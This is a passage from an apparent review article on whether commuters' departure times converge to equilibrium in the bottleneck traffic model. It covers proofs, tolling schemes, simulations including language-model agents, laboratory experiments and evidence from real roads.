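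The theorem of Bar-Gera and colleagues, in which the largest deviation never shrinks, does not apply here because drivers under the slot rule neither keep their order nor follow the slope of cost at their own arrival time. In slot i, where the excess peaks, some drivers move to the previous slot, which does not change E_i because they still depart before the end of slot i. Others move to the next slot, which lowers E_i, so the peak shrinks. In Bar-Gera and colleagues' model, commuters just ahead of the peak face a cost that rises if they arrive later, so none of them would leave later. Under the slot rule, everyone in the slot uses the same cost, and some drivers who were ahead of the peak move later, behind others from their own slot.

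The slot rule is sensitive, however, to slot length and to how drivers judge a slot's cost. With shorter slots, the peak shrinks more slowly and mainly drifts towards the start of the rush hour. If drivers judged a slot by the cost of the first person to leave in it instead of the last, E_i among early arrivals would change in proportion to E_i − E_(i−1), and disturbances would grow. Bar-Gera and colleagues note that Jin's own rule is hard to extend to other versions of the bottleneck model because several parameters must satisfy several conditions.

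The restriction to the equilibrium rush hour also matters. If fewer than one car per minute leaves around minute −80, no queue forms there, and a driver's cost falls by 0.5 for each minute they leave later. Local moves would then empty the start of the rush hour instead of filling it.

### Atomic drivers who settle in order

Satsukawa and colleagues prove a result for P drivers, each of size m, that holds from any starting point. The bridge has capacity μ, so drivers cross at least m/μ minutes apart. No two drivers may leave at the same moment.

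With 101 drivers of size 1, this game has no exact equilibrium in fixed choices. If there is a queue, someone in it can gain by leaving slightly later. If there is no queue, the drivers cross at least a minute apart, so at least one has a schedule cost of 40 or more. That driver could leave around minute 0 instead, wait at most a minute and arrive at most a minute late, for a cost of no more than 3.

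The approximate equilibrium that Satsukawa and colleagues use instead is called an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, where ε is the largest saving that a driver may still be able to make. In the departure pattern that corresponds to the equilibrium with small players, early drivers leave (1 − β)m/μ minutes apart and late drivers (1 + γ)m/μ, which here are 0.5 and 3 minutes. The wider gap limits the possible gain, so

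ε = m(1 + γ)/μ.

If 1,001 drivers of size 0.1 replace the 101 drivers, the rush hour and the cost of 40 stay the same, but ε falls from 3 minutes to 18 seconds.

Drivers in this game forecast the cost of an unused departure time from that day's costs. If the bridge was busy throughout, they draw a straight line between the costs of the drivers who left just before and just after. At equilibrium, drivers leave at minutes −10 and −7, both with a cost of 40, so the forecast for minute −8.5 is also 40. The driver who leaves at −10 would reduce their cost to 38.5 by switching to −8.5, but does not switch because the forecast shows no gain.

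The proof depends on the forecasts because they make the approximate equilibrium a resting point. If drivers knew the costs they would face after moving, they would keep leaving the equilibrium for small gains. The "better responses" in the theorem are therefore moves that look better given yesterday's costs. Models with continuous flow make the same assumption, which is probably more realistic than perfect foresight.

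The proof first shows that the earliest departure moves to minute −80. If the first driver leaves at −70, the last of the 101 drivers crosses at minute 30 or later, at a cost of at least 60. That last driver can gain by leaving at −80, ahead of everyone else, for a cost of 40. If the first driver leaves too early, at −90, their cost is 45. Some later departure time always has a forecast cost of 40 or less, so this driver can gain by moving to it.

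Once someone leaves at minute −80, the next departure in the equilibrium pattern is at −79.5. A driver who leaves at −79.5 waits half a minute and crosses at −79, for a cost of 0.5 + 39.5 = 40. If the second driver leaves later than −79.5, the forecast cost of leaving at −79.5 is below 40, so the last driver, whose cost is at least 40, can gain by moving there. If the second driver leaves too early, at −79.8, they still cross at −79 but their cost is 40.3. They can gain by moving later, which makes room for someone to leave at −79.5.

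The same steps settle the third driver, the fourth and so on. Because the queue is first come, first served, drivers who leave later cannot change the costs of those already settled. So from every state, some sequence of forecast improvements ends at the equilibrium, which makes the game weakly acyclic in this sense.

The order is important. Some later departure times may have a cost below 40 while other drivers are still adjusting, and settled drivers must not move to them. Unsettled drivers must not cut in ahead of settled ones either, because this would delay everyone behind them, who might then want to move again. Drivers who make better responses at random will eventually follow a suitable sequence with probability 1, but Satsukawa and colleagues expect this to happen rarely. If departure times are 0.01 minutes apart over 200 minutes, there are about 20,000 options, and only one of them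 is the next to fill.

They therefore construct a rule that enforces the order. The first driver's cost serves as a reference, and the others try to match it, starting with the earliest. Anyone who matches it stays put until the whole group has finished or got stuck. The outcome then shows whether the first driver left too early or too late:

| First driver leaves | Reference cost | What happens to the others | Correction |
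|---|---|---|---|
| −90 | 45 | All can match 45, but the last driver still waits 25 minutes and so could do better | Start later |
| −80 | 40 | All match 40, and the last driver has no wait | None |
| −70 | 35 | Those who cross after minute 17.5 have costs above 35 | Start earlier |

After each attempt, the rule narrows the range of possible times for the first departure, releases everyone and starts again. Satsukawa and colleagues prove that this process reaches the equilibrium from any initial state with probability 1.

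To follow the rule, drivers need to know the reference cost, who has settled, whether the group is stuck and which first departure times remain possible. Satsukawa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is most directly interpreted as the work of a central controller. They suggest that drivers might find the right start with only local information if the first departure shifted gradually, but they leave this for future research.

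The theorem holds for drivers of any positive size, so it does not require a large ε. But when drivers are smaller, more of them must settle one at a time, and the theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

Satsukawa, Wada and Iryo (2019) had already applied the ordering argument to route choice in *Stochastic stability of dynamic user equilibrium in unidirectional networks*, where drivers have fixed departure times and choose only their routes. In a network with a single origin, for example, nobody who leaves later can overtake a driver on a quickest route. One can therefore assign drivers to routes one by one without affecting those already assigned. Better responses converge in such games, and if drivers make rare mistakes, the system still spends most of its time at equilibrium. Choosing departure times is harder because drivers must also find the right start, and anyone can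 get ahead of others by leaving earlier.

### Tolerance and noise

Commuters might also stop changing their departure times if they ignored small savings. *Day-to-day departure time choice under bounded rationality in the bottleneck model* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) modifies Smith's rule and the network tâtonnement process to allow for this. Transport researchers call the resting states boundedly rational user equilibria. Their definition is the same as that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, but ε now describes the savings commuters ignore instead of the size of a car. The paper shows that such states exist, but that without tolls the departure pattern may not converge to any of them.

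If the process does stop, it may not stop at the user equilibrium. Suppose commuters ignore savings of up to 3 minutes, and one unit of traffic moves from minute 0 to minute −60. Those who leave between −40 and 0 wait a minute longer and have a cost of 43. Nobody can save more than 3 minutes, so the disturbance remains. Bar-Gera and colleagues warn that boundedly rational commuters may end up with a pattern that differs considerably from the user equilibrium. Tolerance could explain why traffic is regular, but not why it would match the equilibrium that Vickrey's model predicts.

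The capacity of real bottlenecks changes with weather and accidents. In *Day-to-day evolution of departure time choice in stochastic capacity bottleneck models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues study boundedly rational travellers under random capacity. They consider travellers who know the road's long-term history and travellers who have only recent experience, both with real-time information.

Random choice can also produce convergence. Suppose the 100 commuters follow the logit rule with noise η, measured in minutes. If two departure patterns differ in the choices of z commuters, each wait differs by at most z minutes and each cost by at most 3z minutes. Under the logit rule, cost differences of this size change the choices of at most 100·3z/(2η) = 150z/η commuters. If η is above 150, this number is less than z, so any two patterns move closer together and the population converges from every starting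 point.

With that much noise, however, commuters hardly respond to cost. If one departure time costs 40 minutes more than another, they choose it only 23 per cent less often. The calculation gives a sufficient condition, so less noise may be enough. Still, it agrees with a numerical finding by André de Palma in 2000 that a logit rule converged when travellers cared relatively little about queues and schedules, which Bar-Gera and colleagues call paradoxical.

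A logit rule also settles at a quantal response equilibrium rather than the user equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, people's noisy choices are consistent with the costs that result from them. *Bottleneck Congestion and Endogenously Determined Departure Times under Bounded Rationality* (Otsubo, 2024) applies this concept to the bottleneck model.

### Tolls that restore convergence

Lamotte and Geroliminis propose a toll that makes a minute of delay equally costly for early and late commuters, which removes the source of the non-monotone morning costs. In the example, the toll for crossing at a given minute, in units of queueing time, is 40 minus the schedule cost of arriving then, or zero if that is negative. It rises from 0 at minute −80 to 40 at minute 0 and falls back to 0 at minute 20. The toll equals the equilibrium wait at each arrival time, so commuters who cross without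 queueing still have a total cost of 40, but they pay money instead of waiting.

Without the toll, an extra minute in the queue raises an early commuter's cost by 0.5 and a late commuter's by 3. With the toll, the extra minute also raises the early commuter's toll by 0.5 and lowers the late commuter's by 2, so the total increase is 1 for both, as it is for evening commuters. If two commuters now switch from around minute 0 to around minute −60 within a lasting queue, the expression in the definition of monotone costs is 0 instead of −5.

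In general, Lamotte and Geroliminis show that costs with this toll are monotone if and only if the marginal utility of time at home never rises over the morning. They cite survey evidence that it falls, and conclude that commuters would reach the social optimum from any starting point under many revision protocols. Their derivation covers only the times when the toll is positive. If a queue lasted beyond minute 20, a minute of delay would again cost 3, so states with very long queues seem to need a separate argument. The planner also must know the equilibrium cost of 40, which depends on the number of commuters and their preferences.

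*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) gives a tolling scheme that requires no information about preferences. The planner sets the toll on each option equal to the extra delay that one more user imposes on others, which creates a potential, and updates the tolls as traffic changes.

One of Sandholm's applications lets commuters leave early, leave late or stay at home. In a simple version with one road, e people leave early and l leave late. The early delay is e, and the late delay is l + e/2, because half of the early traffic spills over into the late period. These costs lack externality symmetry. Sandholm's tolls are e + l/2 for leaving early and l for leaving late. Adding them to the delays gives

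early: 2e + l/2, late: 2l + e/2.

An extra commuter in either group now raises the other group's cost by 1/2, so externality symmetry holds. The potential is the total delay, e² + l² + el/2, minus the private benefits of commuters' choices. The planner does not need to know these benefits, because commuters already take them into account. Since the total delay is convex, every dynamic that satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity leads to the most efficient pattern. Sandholm proves this for networks with more general delay functions, but only for two departure periods, not for a continuous queue.

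The same idea works for atomic players. Satsukawa, Wada and Watling (2022), in *Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users*, study route choice with fixed departure times and charge each driver for the total delay they cause others. When a driver switches routes, their travel time plus toll changes by exactly as much as everyone's total travel time, so total travel time is a potential. The algebra does not depend on the options being routes, so a similar toll would also give a potential to the departure-time game with a finite list of times. Any sequence of better responses must then end, but it may end at a state that only larger, coordinated changes could improve. The paper also compares tolls adjusted to traffic from day to day with tolls fixed in advance at their optimal level. The adjustable tolls lowered total travel time more smoothly and led to more efficient states.

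Guo and colleagues prove that when commuters ignore small savings, a toll adjusted from day to day leads the departure pattern to the social optimum, even though the same process may not converge without a toll.

These schemes show that changing the costs can be enough to make commuters converge, but they do not explain why traffic is regular on roads without such tolls. They also lead to the social optimum, which has no queue in the bottleneck model, rather than to the congested equilibrium whose stability is in doubt.

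### Suitable behaviour or coordination

One can read the results without tolls as evidence that commuters can reach the equilibrium if they behave in a suitable way. Satsukawa and colleagues' theorem rules out traps in their atomic game, since from every state a sequence of moves that each look better to the mover leads to the equilibrium. Ordinary habits might have some of the same effects as their rule. People who are satisfied with their commute often don't look for small improvements, which would keep settled drivers at their current departure times. Everyone could learn from traffic reports when the queue usually begins. Drivers need even less information under Jin's local rule, because they only compare neighbouring departure times.

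Each of these rules contains something that commuters acting alone would not obviously have. Jin's 2020 model assigns them balanced departure rates, and the local rule confines them to the equilibrium rush hour. Satsukawa and colleagues provide a procedure for finding minute −80, which depends on the number of commuters, the bridge's capacity and everyone's preferences. Their settled drivers must also pass up time savings they can see, although the other drivers move in order to save time.

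Other procedures find the equilibrium without describing commuters. In *A Two-Stage Iteration Method for Solving the Departure Time Choice Problem*, Guo, Yang and Huang prove that travel costs are not even quasi-monotone, a weaker condition than monotonicity. They then construct an iteration and prove that it reaches the user equilibrium on a network of parallel links. A computer can carry out the two stages in the right order, but we can infer little from this about people who decide separately.

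On balance, the proofs suggest that commuters need some coordination. They show that some adjustment processes can reach the equilibrium, but the only global results without tolls rely on complete information or a shared procedure. Satsukawa and colleagues describe their rule as a naive formulation and call for more natural ones. The coordination need not be deliberate, however. If fixed working hours and old habits keep the queue starting at about the same time every day, commuters may already know that time, which is the hardest information to find by trial and error.

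## Simulations of departure-time adjustment

The rules in the last section were designed to reach equilibrium. Most simulated commuters follow rules that were not, and their behavior shows how departure times change from day to day when they don't reach equilibrium. In some simulations, departure times seem to converge for months before moving away again.

### A cycle that looks like progress

The simplest case can be worked out by hand. The 100 commuters with β = 0.5 and γ = 2, whose bridge lets through one car per minute, can leave only on the minute. Each day, every commuter leaves at the time that would have been best the day before. On the first day they all leave at minute 0. Anyone who had left at minute −1 would have crossed ahead of the whole queue, so the next day everyone leaves at −1, the day after that at −2, and so on.

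| Day | Everyone leaves at minute | Average wait | Average schedule cost | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 41 | −40 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 81 | −80 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 82 | 20 | 50 | 140 | 190 |
| 83 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

On day 81, leaving at minute 20, after the queue had cleared, would have been slightly better than leaving at minute −81. Everyone therefore leaves at minute 20 on day 82 and finds that the bridge was empty at minute 0, so the cycle restarts. The average cost falls every day for 80 days and then nearly triples in one day. Over the cycle it is about 98 minutes, compared with 40 at equilibrium.

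The length of the cycle depends on the time grid. If commuters could leave only every five minutes, the cycle would last 18 days instead of 82, with the same bridge and preferences. The cycle also depends on an extreme step size, since all the commuters switch at once. Published simulations mostly use smaller steps, but the time grid and step size still affect their results.

Satsukawa and colleagues argue that the unstable rules in the literature fail because nothing draws the first departure towards its equilibrium time. Their explanation fits this example, where the first departure passes through every minute from 0 to −80 and then jumps to 20.

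### Runs that keep moving

According to Bar-Gera and colleagues, André de Palma's numerical study in 2000 was the first to examine day-to-day stability in the bottleneck model. De Palma tried four rules that shift travellers towards departure times with lower costs. The departure pattern often oscillated without settling, except under the logit rule, where it settled when choices were noisy enough.

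In the 2008 numerical test, the queue was still changing shape from one ten-day interval to the next after 300 days of adjustment. A figure from the test, which Iryo later reproduced in a talk, plots the queue on days 300, 310, 320, 330 and 340. It covers arrivals at the bottleneck from an hour before the reference time to 24 minutes after it, and delays of up to half an hour.

Guo, Yang and Huang's five day-to-day dynamics also failed to settle in their numerical examples, which Bar-Gera and colleagues describe as extensive.

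These simulations are weaker evidence than the proofs, because departure times that are still changing after 340 days could converge by day 3,000. Even 340 days may be a short time if few commuters reconsider each day. If one in a hundred does, the average commuter has only three or four chances to switch.

### Runs that settle

In 2021, Amit Daly and Hillel Bar-Gera explored a different rule, based on what their title calls "maximum-to-minimum shifts". Bar-Gera and colleagues report that it was relatively stable but needed many iterations, and that the evidence for convergence is only numerical. They also report that Jin's local rule, in which drivers move only to neighbouring departure times, converged in Jin's own experiments.

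Satsukawa and colleagues simulated 101 drivers under their rule, in which drivers settle in order of departure, using the same capacity, β and γ as in the example. Drivers can depart at 0.01-minute intervals between −100 and 100 minutes, and one driver moves at a time. They measure distance from equilibrium as the root mean squared error of drivers' costs relative to the equilibrium cost of 40.

In the first run, one driver starts at the correct time, minute −80, and the others start at random times between −80 and 100. Departures are so spread out that there is hardly any queue. The error should begin at roughly 64 minutes, mostly because some drivers arrive very late, and it falls to zero. In the second run, the first driver starts at the wrong time. The error still reaches zero, but it jumps whenever that driver's departure time changes and the others have to settle again.

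To speed up the runs, Satsukawa and colleagues had each simulated driver check the exact departure time that would match the first driver's cost before trying up to 100 random times. Without this check, 100 random draws from some 20,000 departure times would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including the right one. In the second run, the program corrected the first departure only after 10,000 better responses, about 100 per driver, had failed to settle another driver. The runs confirm that the procedure works, but they do not show how long real commuters would take to settle.

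### How far off the equilibrium is

Many uses of the bottleneck model need only a good estimate of congestion costs. Lamotte and Geroliminis suggested in March 2018 that the most important practical question was perhaps whether traffic stays close enough to equilibrium for analysts to ignore the instability. They thought existing knowledge was hardly enough to answer it.

In simulations, Lamotte (2018), *Congestion and departure time choice equilibrium in urban road networks*, finds that the remaining oscillations change how the cost of congestion divides between its components, but that the equilibrium still gives a "remarkably accurate" average cost. *Scheduling trips through a bottleneck* also uses simulations to study when the equilibrium approximates a system that keeps changing, and finds some systematic biases.

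At the standard model's equilibrium, the average commuter in the example has 20 minutes of queueing and a schedule cost equivalent to another 20 minutes. No departure pattern has a lower total schedule cost, because the equilibrium solves the planner's linear programme. Oscillation can therefore only raise the schedule cost, and if the total stays at 40 minutes, queueing must fall. For instance, if the bridge were busy from minute −90 to minute 10, the average schedule cost would be 21.25 minutes, leaving 18.75 for queueing. A planner who relied on the equilibrium would then slightly overestimate queueing time and underestimate schedule cost.

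The average is not always accurate, as the 82-day cycle shows. But it cannot be too high if commuters' average regret tends to zero and nobody leaves before minute −80. A commuter who always left at that minute, ahead of everyone else, would then have a cost of 40 every day, whatever the others did. Commuters whose average regret tends to zero therefore cannot have a long-run average cost above 40, even if the queue never settles. The commuters in the 82-day cycle are far from meeting the regret condition, since each could have saved 58 minutes a day by always leaving at −80. The argument sets no lower limit on the average cost, and regret need not tend to zero for commuters who follow other rules.

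Lamotte also finds that differences among commuters can reduce the effects of instability. This is compatible with the theorem of Bar-Gera and colleagues, in which commuters also differ but never return to equilibrium, because the theorem concerns the largest deviation in the queue at any arrival time, while Lamotte's result on accuracy concerns the average cost.

The earlier disturbance, in which the wait was up to 3 minutes too long for people who arrived between minutes −70 and −50, illustrates the difference. In the example with 100 commuters, it affects only 20 of them, by 1.5 minutes on average. The root mean squared error is about 0.8 minutes, and the average cost is 40.3 instead of 40. Under the theorem, the largest deviation never falls below 3 minutes, but the error in the average cost is less than 1 per cent.

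A smaller oscillation can still be permanent, since differences among commuters could keep a disturbance small without removing it. Simulated commuters also do not necessarily meet the theorem's conditions.

### Grids, steps and noise

Oscillation in a simulation may come from the program rather than the model. Guo and colleagues proved that the same five rules fail in continuous time, which is a stronger check than rerunning the simulation with smaller steps. Large daily steps may enlarge the oscillations in their examples but cannot be the only cause. Iryo also had a theoretical analysis alongside the numerical test, although it relied on approximations. Bar-Gera and colleagues mention no comparable check in their account of de Palma's runs.

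Lamotte and Geroliminis simulate both the morning and the evening commute, and their simulations illustrate the contrast their theorem predicts. Comparing the two is also another test of what causes oscillation. If both simulations use the same grid, steps and adjustment rule, and only the morning one oscillates, the cause must lie in the commuters' preferences.

Satsukawa and colleagues avoid large steps by moving one driver at a time. They also choose a grid that contains every equilibrium departure time. If early drivers leave half a minute apart in equilibrium, a one-minute grid would omit some of their departure times, so the simulation could not reach the equilibrium under any rule.

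Simulating even a simple local rule requires extra assumptions. Bar-Gera and colleagues consider adding a fixed multiple of the slope of cost to each day's wait. In the 3-minute excess example, the wait would rise just before minute −60 and fall just after it, breaking a continuous queue in two. Elsewhere, the formula could produce negative waits. To give a workable example, they shrink the adjustment near such breaks and keep the wait from falling below a set fraction of its previous value.

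Random choice creates a further difficulty because traffic never settles into a fixed pattern. The counterpart to an equilibrium is a stationary distribution, which gives the long-run probability of each traffic pattern. Iryo, Watling and Hazelton (2026), in *Impacts of within-day decision-making within a stochastic process traffic assignment model*, distinguish two kinds of movement within this distribution. In random fluctuations, the system varies around a typical state, while in stochastic periodicity it follows trends that look like cycles. They measure stochastic periodicity with an "instability index", and use other measures for how widely the states spread and how fast the system approaches its long-run behaviour.

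Iryo and colleagues' experiments include departure-time choice on a single road, and let commuters revise their choice during the day. In most models, commuters fix today's departure time before the day begins, using only what happened on earlier days. Here, someone who usually leaves at 8:30 may reconsider at 8:00 with the latest traffic information, but can no longer choose to leave at 7:45. They find that such decisions affect both the stability of the system and its recovery from disturbances.

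### Learning agents

Some recent simulations replace the formula for switching with a large language model that reads a traveller's past trips and chooses the next departure time. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) simulates 40 such agents for 40 days on a road with a bottleneck of 60 cars per hour. The drive takes 30 minutes without a queue, and work starts at 9:00. The penalty is 1 unit per minute early, 3 per minute of travel and 10 per minute late. At equilibrium, people would arrive at a steady rate from 8:24 to 9:04.

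The agents ended with roughly uniform arrivals between 8:30 and 9:07, which Liu and colleagues regard as very close to the benchmark. Arrivals are a weak test, however, because the bottleneck releases one car per minute whenever there is a queue. Almost any departure pattern that maintains a queue therefore produces uniform arrivals, so departures are more informative. The last column of the table is calculated from the bottleneck model's formulas.

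| Leaves home | Days 1–10 | Days 31–40 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:45–8:00 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 24% |
| 8:00–8:15 | 18.3% | 97.5% | 56% |
| 8:15–8:30 | 74.8% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 8:30–8:45 | 6.6% | 0% | 2% |

By this measure, the agents settled far from equilibrium. An agent who left at 8:15 and arrived at 9:07 would have queued for 22 minutes and been 7 minutes late, a combined penalty equivalent to about 45 minutes of travel on top of the normal drive. Leaving at 7:54, before almost everyone else, would have reduced the penalty to about 12 minutes.

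The prompts partly explain why the agents stopped there. They included an instruction to avoid significant changes unless necessary, which can keep a population's departure times from changing, whatever they are, as can happen when commuters ignore small savings. They also included a reminder that other people were adjusting too. Without it, the agents tended to leave earlier, run into congestion and leave earlier again, much like the commuters in the 82-day cycle.

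*GATSim* (2025) simulates a town of language-model agents who can change their departure times, routes and means of transport. On the first day, most left home around 7:20 for an 8:00 start, and only seven arrived on time. Over the next two days, the peak spread out and congestion fell. The paper describes this as movement towards equilibrium but acknowledges that three days are too few to show full convergence. They are also too few to distinguish convergence from the start of a cycle, since costs in the 82-day example fall for 80 days before they jump.

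## Evidence from laboratory players and from roads

Simulated commuters follow whatever rule the programmer gives them, so to see what rules people follow, experimenters pay volunteers to make the same imaginary trip many times on a computer. The experimenters set how much less a slow or badly timed trip earns, so they know every cost and can calculate the equilibrium in advance. Commuters on real roads have real reasons to arrive on time, but researchers have to estimate their costs and rarely see individual choices.

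### Eighteen players on two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of players on that road. At equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. If one player then switched roads, that player's trip would take 32 or 33 units. Because this is a congestion game, players who switched one at a time, and only to shorten their trips, would always end at this split.

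In the experiment, all players chose a road at the same time. In six sessions they learned only their own travel time after each round, and in the other six they also learned the travel time on the road they had not taken.

On average, 5.98 players took the side road in the first six sessions and 6.06 in the others, almost exactly the equilibrium number. But the number kept varying from round to round until the end of every session, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9 players. An average of four to five of the 18 players changed roads each round. They switched somewhat less when they knew both travel times, perhaps because they no longer had to try a road to find out how long it took.

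These fluctuations added little to the players' travel time. If d more players than at equilibrium take the side road, the total travel time is 540 − 6d + 5d². With the observed averages and standard deviations, the average trip took about 30.8 units instead of the 30 at equilibrium. An observer who saw only average flows and travel times would have thought that the groups had reached equilibrium, even though individual players' choices did not converge.

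Players who changed roads more tended to earn less. One likely reason is that several players reacted to the same bad trip by switching, which crowded the other road. About 44 per cent of the players clearly tended to change roads after a bad trip and stay after a good one. Another 14 per cent did the opposite, which makes sense if they expected a fast road to become crowded. Four players never changed roads.

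Traffic can also fluctuate in equilibrium. In this game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, every player takes the main road with 68 per cent probability in each round, so the number of players on each road keeps varying. But this equilibrium predicts an average of only 5.7 players on the side road, and 72 per cent more road changes than the players made. Selten and colleagues reject it and describe the behaviour as fluctuations around the 12:6 split.

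People kept switching even in a game that has a potential function and for which the convergence proofs hold. If they also keep switching in a departure-time experiment, that by itself is not evidence that the bottleneck model's cost structure causes the switching.

### Departure times in the laboratory

*Modèle de congestion routière à deux itinéraires* (Gabuthy and Neveu, 2002) reports an early experiment in Lyon in which groups of eight chose both a road and a departure period over 15 rounds. A free road let one car through per period and a toll road let two through. After each round, players learned their own results and how many others had made the same choice. At equilibrium, three players would take the free road when the toll was low and four when it was high. The observed averages were 2.8 and 3.5. Players avoided severe congestion, but their departures did not follow the predicted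 distribution.

Gabuthy, Neveu and Denant-Boèmont (2006), in *The Coordination Problem in a Structural Model of Peak-Period Congestion*, again offered players two routes. Travel costs moved towards their equilibrium level as players gained experience, but choices still fluctuated substantially until the end of the experiment, and the researchers rejected the Nash prediction.

In *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information* (2007), Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues used a game with one bottleneck and varied the cost of delay and how much players knew about past departures. Travel costs were close to the predicted ones in every version. In a second study, they used four times as many drivers, and coordination did not get worse. This is mildly encouraging for applying the results to real roads, which have far more drivers than any laboratory experiment.

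*Departure Times in Y-Shaped Traffic Networks with Multiple Bottlenecks* (Daniel, Gisches and Rapoport, 2009) used a large group to test the surprising prediction that, when commuters pass through one bottleneck after another, widening an upstream bottleneck can raise everyone's total travel cost at equilibrium. Otsubo lists this experiment among those in which the overall pattern of departures came close to a mixed equilibrium.

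According to Otsubo, experiments that tested an equilibrium in fixed choices, or the user equilibrium, found no support for it. Those that tested a mixed equilibrium found a close match with overall departures, apart from a slight tendency to leave late. Both findings can hold because an equilibrium in fixed choices predicts that each player will settle on a departure time, while a mixed equilibrium predicts only how often each time is chosen. Players can therefore match the mixed equilibrium on average even if they keep switching times.

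Otsubo's own experiment, run in October 2023, shows how averages can approach equilibrium without individuals settling on a departure time. The 120 students played in groups of ten, and each chose a departure time 40 times. They could leave at five-minute intervals from 8:00 to 9:30, work began at 9:00, and each car took five minutes to pass the bottleneck. Players saw only their own results. Half of the groups faced lower penalties for being early or late, relative to the penalty for travel time (β was about 0.2 and γ about 1), and the other half faced higher ones (about 0.8 and 4).

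In the predicted equilibrium, everyone again randomises. When the penalty for travel time is low, each player leaves at 8:20 with 76 per cent probability, so seven or eight of the ten typically join the queue together, in random order.

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 | Rounds 31–40 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average departure, expensive travel time | 8:35 | 8:33 | 8:33 | 8:34 | 8:31 |
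| Average trip in minutes, expensive travel time | 12.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Average departure, cheap travel time | 8:35 | 8:29 | 8:26 | 8:26 | 8:24 |
| Average trip in minutes, cheap travel time | 17.6 | 20.8 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 |

When the cost of travel time was low, players first left 11 minutes too late on average, but by the end they left two minutes too late. When the cost was high, they still left about three minutes too late at the end and had not improved since the middle of the experiment. Quantal response equilibrium, which allows for noisy choices, predicted the last 12 rounds better than the exact mixed equilibrium in 11 of the 12 groups, though only slightly better when the cost of travel time was high.

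Individual players differed in how they randomised. In one group, one player kept choosing the same departure time, some usually left earlier than predicted and some later, and one came very close to the equilibrium probabilities. People with different habits can therefore produce much the same overall pattern as people who all randomise alike.

Fluctuations have persisted in longer games. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Departure time choice behavior in commute problem with stochastic bottleneck capacity*, had six groups of 20 students play 150 rounds with a bottleneck whose capacity changed at random every round. Three groups saw only their own costs, and three saw the cost of every departure time. In the group that the paper follows round by round, the number of players departing at each time fluctuated throughout. The random capacity partly caused the changes in players' costs, especially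 for departures near the start of work.

Average costs in that experiment were not equal either. They were lowest for departures around 8:10, which was also the most popular time, and high for departures at or after 9:00, when work began. Times with more variable costs tended to have higher average costs, and Liu and colleagues conclude that players considered variability as well as the average.

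Road capacity may also matter. Sun, Gong and Tan (2024) found that players reached user equilibrium easily at medium capacity but with difficulty at low or high capacity.

### The rule that players seem to follow

Several of these experimenters model their players' behaviour as reinforcement learning, in which people become more likely to repeat choices that have earned them good payoffs. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that a version with no adjustable parameters described individual behaviour best. In the basic model that Selten and colleagues extended, a player picks each option with probability proportional to the total payoff it has earned them so far.

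This model suggests one reason why the numbers never settle. A player who earns about 10 points per round has some 2,000 points after 200 rounds, so one more trip changes the probability of choosing either road by less than half a percentage point. Learning has almost stopped by then, but the player still chooses at random, so the numbers can keep fluctuating even if the probabilities are close to a resting point.

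On average, the basic rule moves a player's probabilities in the direction given by the replicator equation, in steps that shrink as payoffs accumulate. Iryo proved that the morning equilibrium is not Lyapunov stable under the replicator dynamic, but a laboratory game may be too short for this instability to appear. Because the steps shrink, total adjustment grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a group might stay near an unstable equilibrium for the whole session.

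The connection is also loose. To reproduce their data, Selten and colleagues had to add two habits, changing roads after a bad trip and changing roads after a good one. A more direct test would have similar groups play morning and evening versions of the same game, as in the simulations that compare the two commutes.

### The preferences of real commuters

Experimenters set β and γ in the laboratory, but researchers have to estimate them for real commuters, mostly from surveys. Yang, Giardina and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Scheduling Preferences in Dynamic Departure Time Models*, cite a standard benchmark that Kenneth Small obtained in 1987 from a survey of 527 American commuters, with β at about 0.61 and γ at about 2.38.

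These values support the model's assumption that being early is less unpleasant than queueing. With them, the rush hour of the 100 commuters in the earlier example would still run from about minute −80 to minute 20, but each commuter's cost would rise from 40 to about 49. The costs would still not be monotone, so realistic preferences do not remove the condition that the instability results point to.

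Yang and colleagues know of only one attempt to estimate the two ratios directly from congestion. It treats the road as a single bottleneck in equilibrium and infers β and γ from how quickly travel times rise and fall. Because this method assumes equilibrium, its estimates cannot be used to test whether the same traffic is in equilibrium.

Yang and colleagues propose a method that lets β, γ and the desired arrival time differ from person to person. It takes the day's travel times as given and finds the distribution of preferences that makes the observed arrivals most likely. They validate it on synthetic data. The method still assumes that each commuter chose the best time to travel.

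Evidence on how congestion forms is mixed. At three highway bottlenecks with afternoon queues, the number of cars getting through per minute did not change as the queue grew, as Vickrey's model assumes. In Bangalore, a congestion-charge experiment using GPS data found that commuters were moderately inflexible about their schedules and valued their time highly. But delay there rose only moderately, and linearly, with traffic density. In simulations based on these results, the best possible charges reduced travel times only a little, whereas in the bottleneck model a toll can eliminate the queue. Proofs about a single bottleneck may therefore apply poorly to a city where congestion is spread over many streets.

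### Traffic from one day to the next

Bar-Gera and colleagues describe real traffic as fairly regular, relying on empirical studies by Rakha and van Aerde (1995), Weijermars and van Berkum (2005), Wang and co-authors (2015) and Crawford and co-authors (2017).

Such regularity can occur even when many drivers switch roads. If a thousand of the 18-player groups from the two-road experiment played independently, an average of about 6,000 of the 18,000 drivers would take a side road, with a standard deviation of about 54, or less than 1 per cent of that average. Yet about 4,500 drivers would change roads each day. The proportion of drivers on each road would fluctuate much more in a single group, even though individuals behaved in exactly the same way.

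Switching averages out like this only if people's choices are largely independent. When thousands of drivers react to the same travel times, their moves add up, and the swings do not shrink relative to the population as it grows. Regular traffic is therefore good evidence against large collective swings. For example, a statistical adjustment for weekdays would not hide the sudden jump in costs at the end of the 82-day cycle.

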